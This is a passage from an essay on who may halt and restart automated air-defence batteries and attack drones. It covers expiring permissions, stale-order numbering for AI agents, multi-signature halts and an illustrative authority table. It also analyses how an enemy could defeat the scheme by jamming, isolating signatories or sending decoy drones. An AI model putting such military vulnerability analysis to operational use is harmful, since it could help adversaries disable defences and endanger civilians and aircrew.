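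A permission that expires is a possible compromise. Each battery could stay in automatic mode for an hour after its last authenticated contact and then switch to manual. If a halt order could not get through, a faulty battery would stay in automatic mode for an hour at most, and an enemy would have to jam a battery for a full hour to end its automatic fire. A shorter period limits the harm from a fault but makes jamming work sooner.

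The force can also make blackouts less likely. The Army's manual recommends planning four ways to communicate, with backups that do not rely on the primary one. Halt orders could have their own channel, and batteries could acknowledge each order. If ten of the twelve acknowledged a halt, the commander would know which two might still be firing and could warn aircraft to avoid them.

Orders can also arrive late and out of sequence. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a numbering system for software agents. The number goes up whenever an agent's authority changes, and a checkpoint rejects any action approved under an old number. In his example, a trading agent's order is approved under number 41 and waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, which raises the number to 42, so the checkpoint rejects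 the order. Shajari tested the design only on simulated trading. In an air defence network, similar numbers could stop a delayed "resume" message from cancelling a newer halt. They could also stop a fire order approved before a halt from taking effect after the restart.

A battery can also lose contact while it is halted. If it is at weapons hold under a truce, its last orders keep it there even after the truce collapses. An expiry time on the halt would prevent this, but it would also let the battery resume without anyone checking whether the reason for the halt still applied. If the halt expired into manual fire, a crew would at least make that judgement.

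### When signatories are dead or cut off

Under a multi-signature rule, an enemy can prevent a halt by killing or isolating the people who must sign. If each officer has an independent 20 per cent chance of being unreachable, at least two of three can be reached 89.6 per cent of the time, and at least two of five can be reached 99.3 per cent of the time. The larger pool helps much less if all five officers work in one building.

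The rule should name posts instead of individuals, so that whoever replaces a dead officer can sign in her place. Even then, sometimes only one signatory can be reached. Keeping the requirement at two signatures would make a halt impossible in those cases, but lowering it to one would let an enemy isolate the other signatories and deceive the one who is left, or let a disloyal officer jam her colleagues' communications and order the halt alone.

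A sensible fallback is to let the remaining officer order a smaller halt. She might be allowed to switch the theater's batteries to manual, but not to order them to cease fire. A force that automated its defences to save on crews would not have the option of switching to manual.

### An illustrative rule

The table combines these answers into one rule, as an illustration and not a recommendation for any real force. The rule assumes every battery has a crew that can fire by hand. The five posts are senior positions in the theater, including the theater commander's. The people who hold them work in different places and rely on different information.

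| Scope | Who may halt | What stops | Who may restart | If contact is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engagement | Anyone in the fire unit; a neighbouring unit or friendly pilot, for two minutes | Fire at one target, and missiles in flight if possible | The unit's commander, after identifying the target again | The crew decides |
| One attack drone | Its operator | New attacks; it can still fly and observe | The operator and her superior | No new attacks; it returns after a set time |
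| One battery, suspected fault | Its captain, with no cap; the third such halt in a ring alerts the brigade commander | Automatic fire | The captain; or the brigade commander, with a recorded reason and through the crew | Automatic for an hour, then manual; stays manual if already halted |
| One battery, planned outage | The brigade commander, for two batteries at most and never neighbours | The battery's operation | The captain | The captain may return it to service early |
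| The ring | The brigade commander for manual fire; she and a second officer for a cease fire | Automatic fire, or all fire | The brigade commander, six batteries at a time | As for one battery; a cease fire expires into manual fire |
| A theater's air defences | Any one of the five posts for manual fire; any two for a cease fire | Automatic fire, or all fire | Any two posts, half the batteries at a time; any one during a raid, for manual fire only | As for the ring |
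| A theater's attack drones | Any one of the five posts | New attacks | Any three posts | No new attacks |
| The whole force | The Secretary of Defense | Automatic fire in defences; new attacks elsewhere | The Secretary, one theater at a time, with each theater commander's agreement | Each theater commander decides for her theater |

An order to halt a radar or the fusion node would fall under the row that matched how much of the force it would effectively halt, according to a list checked in exercises. The President could override any row.

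Suppose a bad software update reaches every battery in the theater overnight. The captain of battery 3 sees her battery engage an airliner, holds fire and switches to manual. The captains of batteries 7 and 10 do the same within minutes, and the third switch to manual alerts the brigade commander, who puts the whole ring on manual. An officer in one of the five posts then puts the whole theater on manual. Each step needs only one person's decision, and the batteries can still fire at missiles throughout.

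An enemy could try to provoke the same sequence with drones that imitate airliners. If the officers were deceived, a few cheap drones would halt automatic fire across the theater, though crews could still fire manually. The rule is weaker when the radar picture is false, because switching to manual fire then helps little. Only a cease fire would stop the crews, and a cease fire for a ring or the theater requires a second officer, who may be looking at the same false picture.
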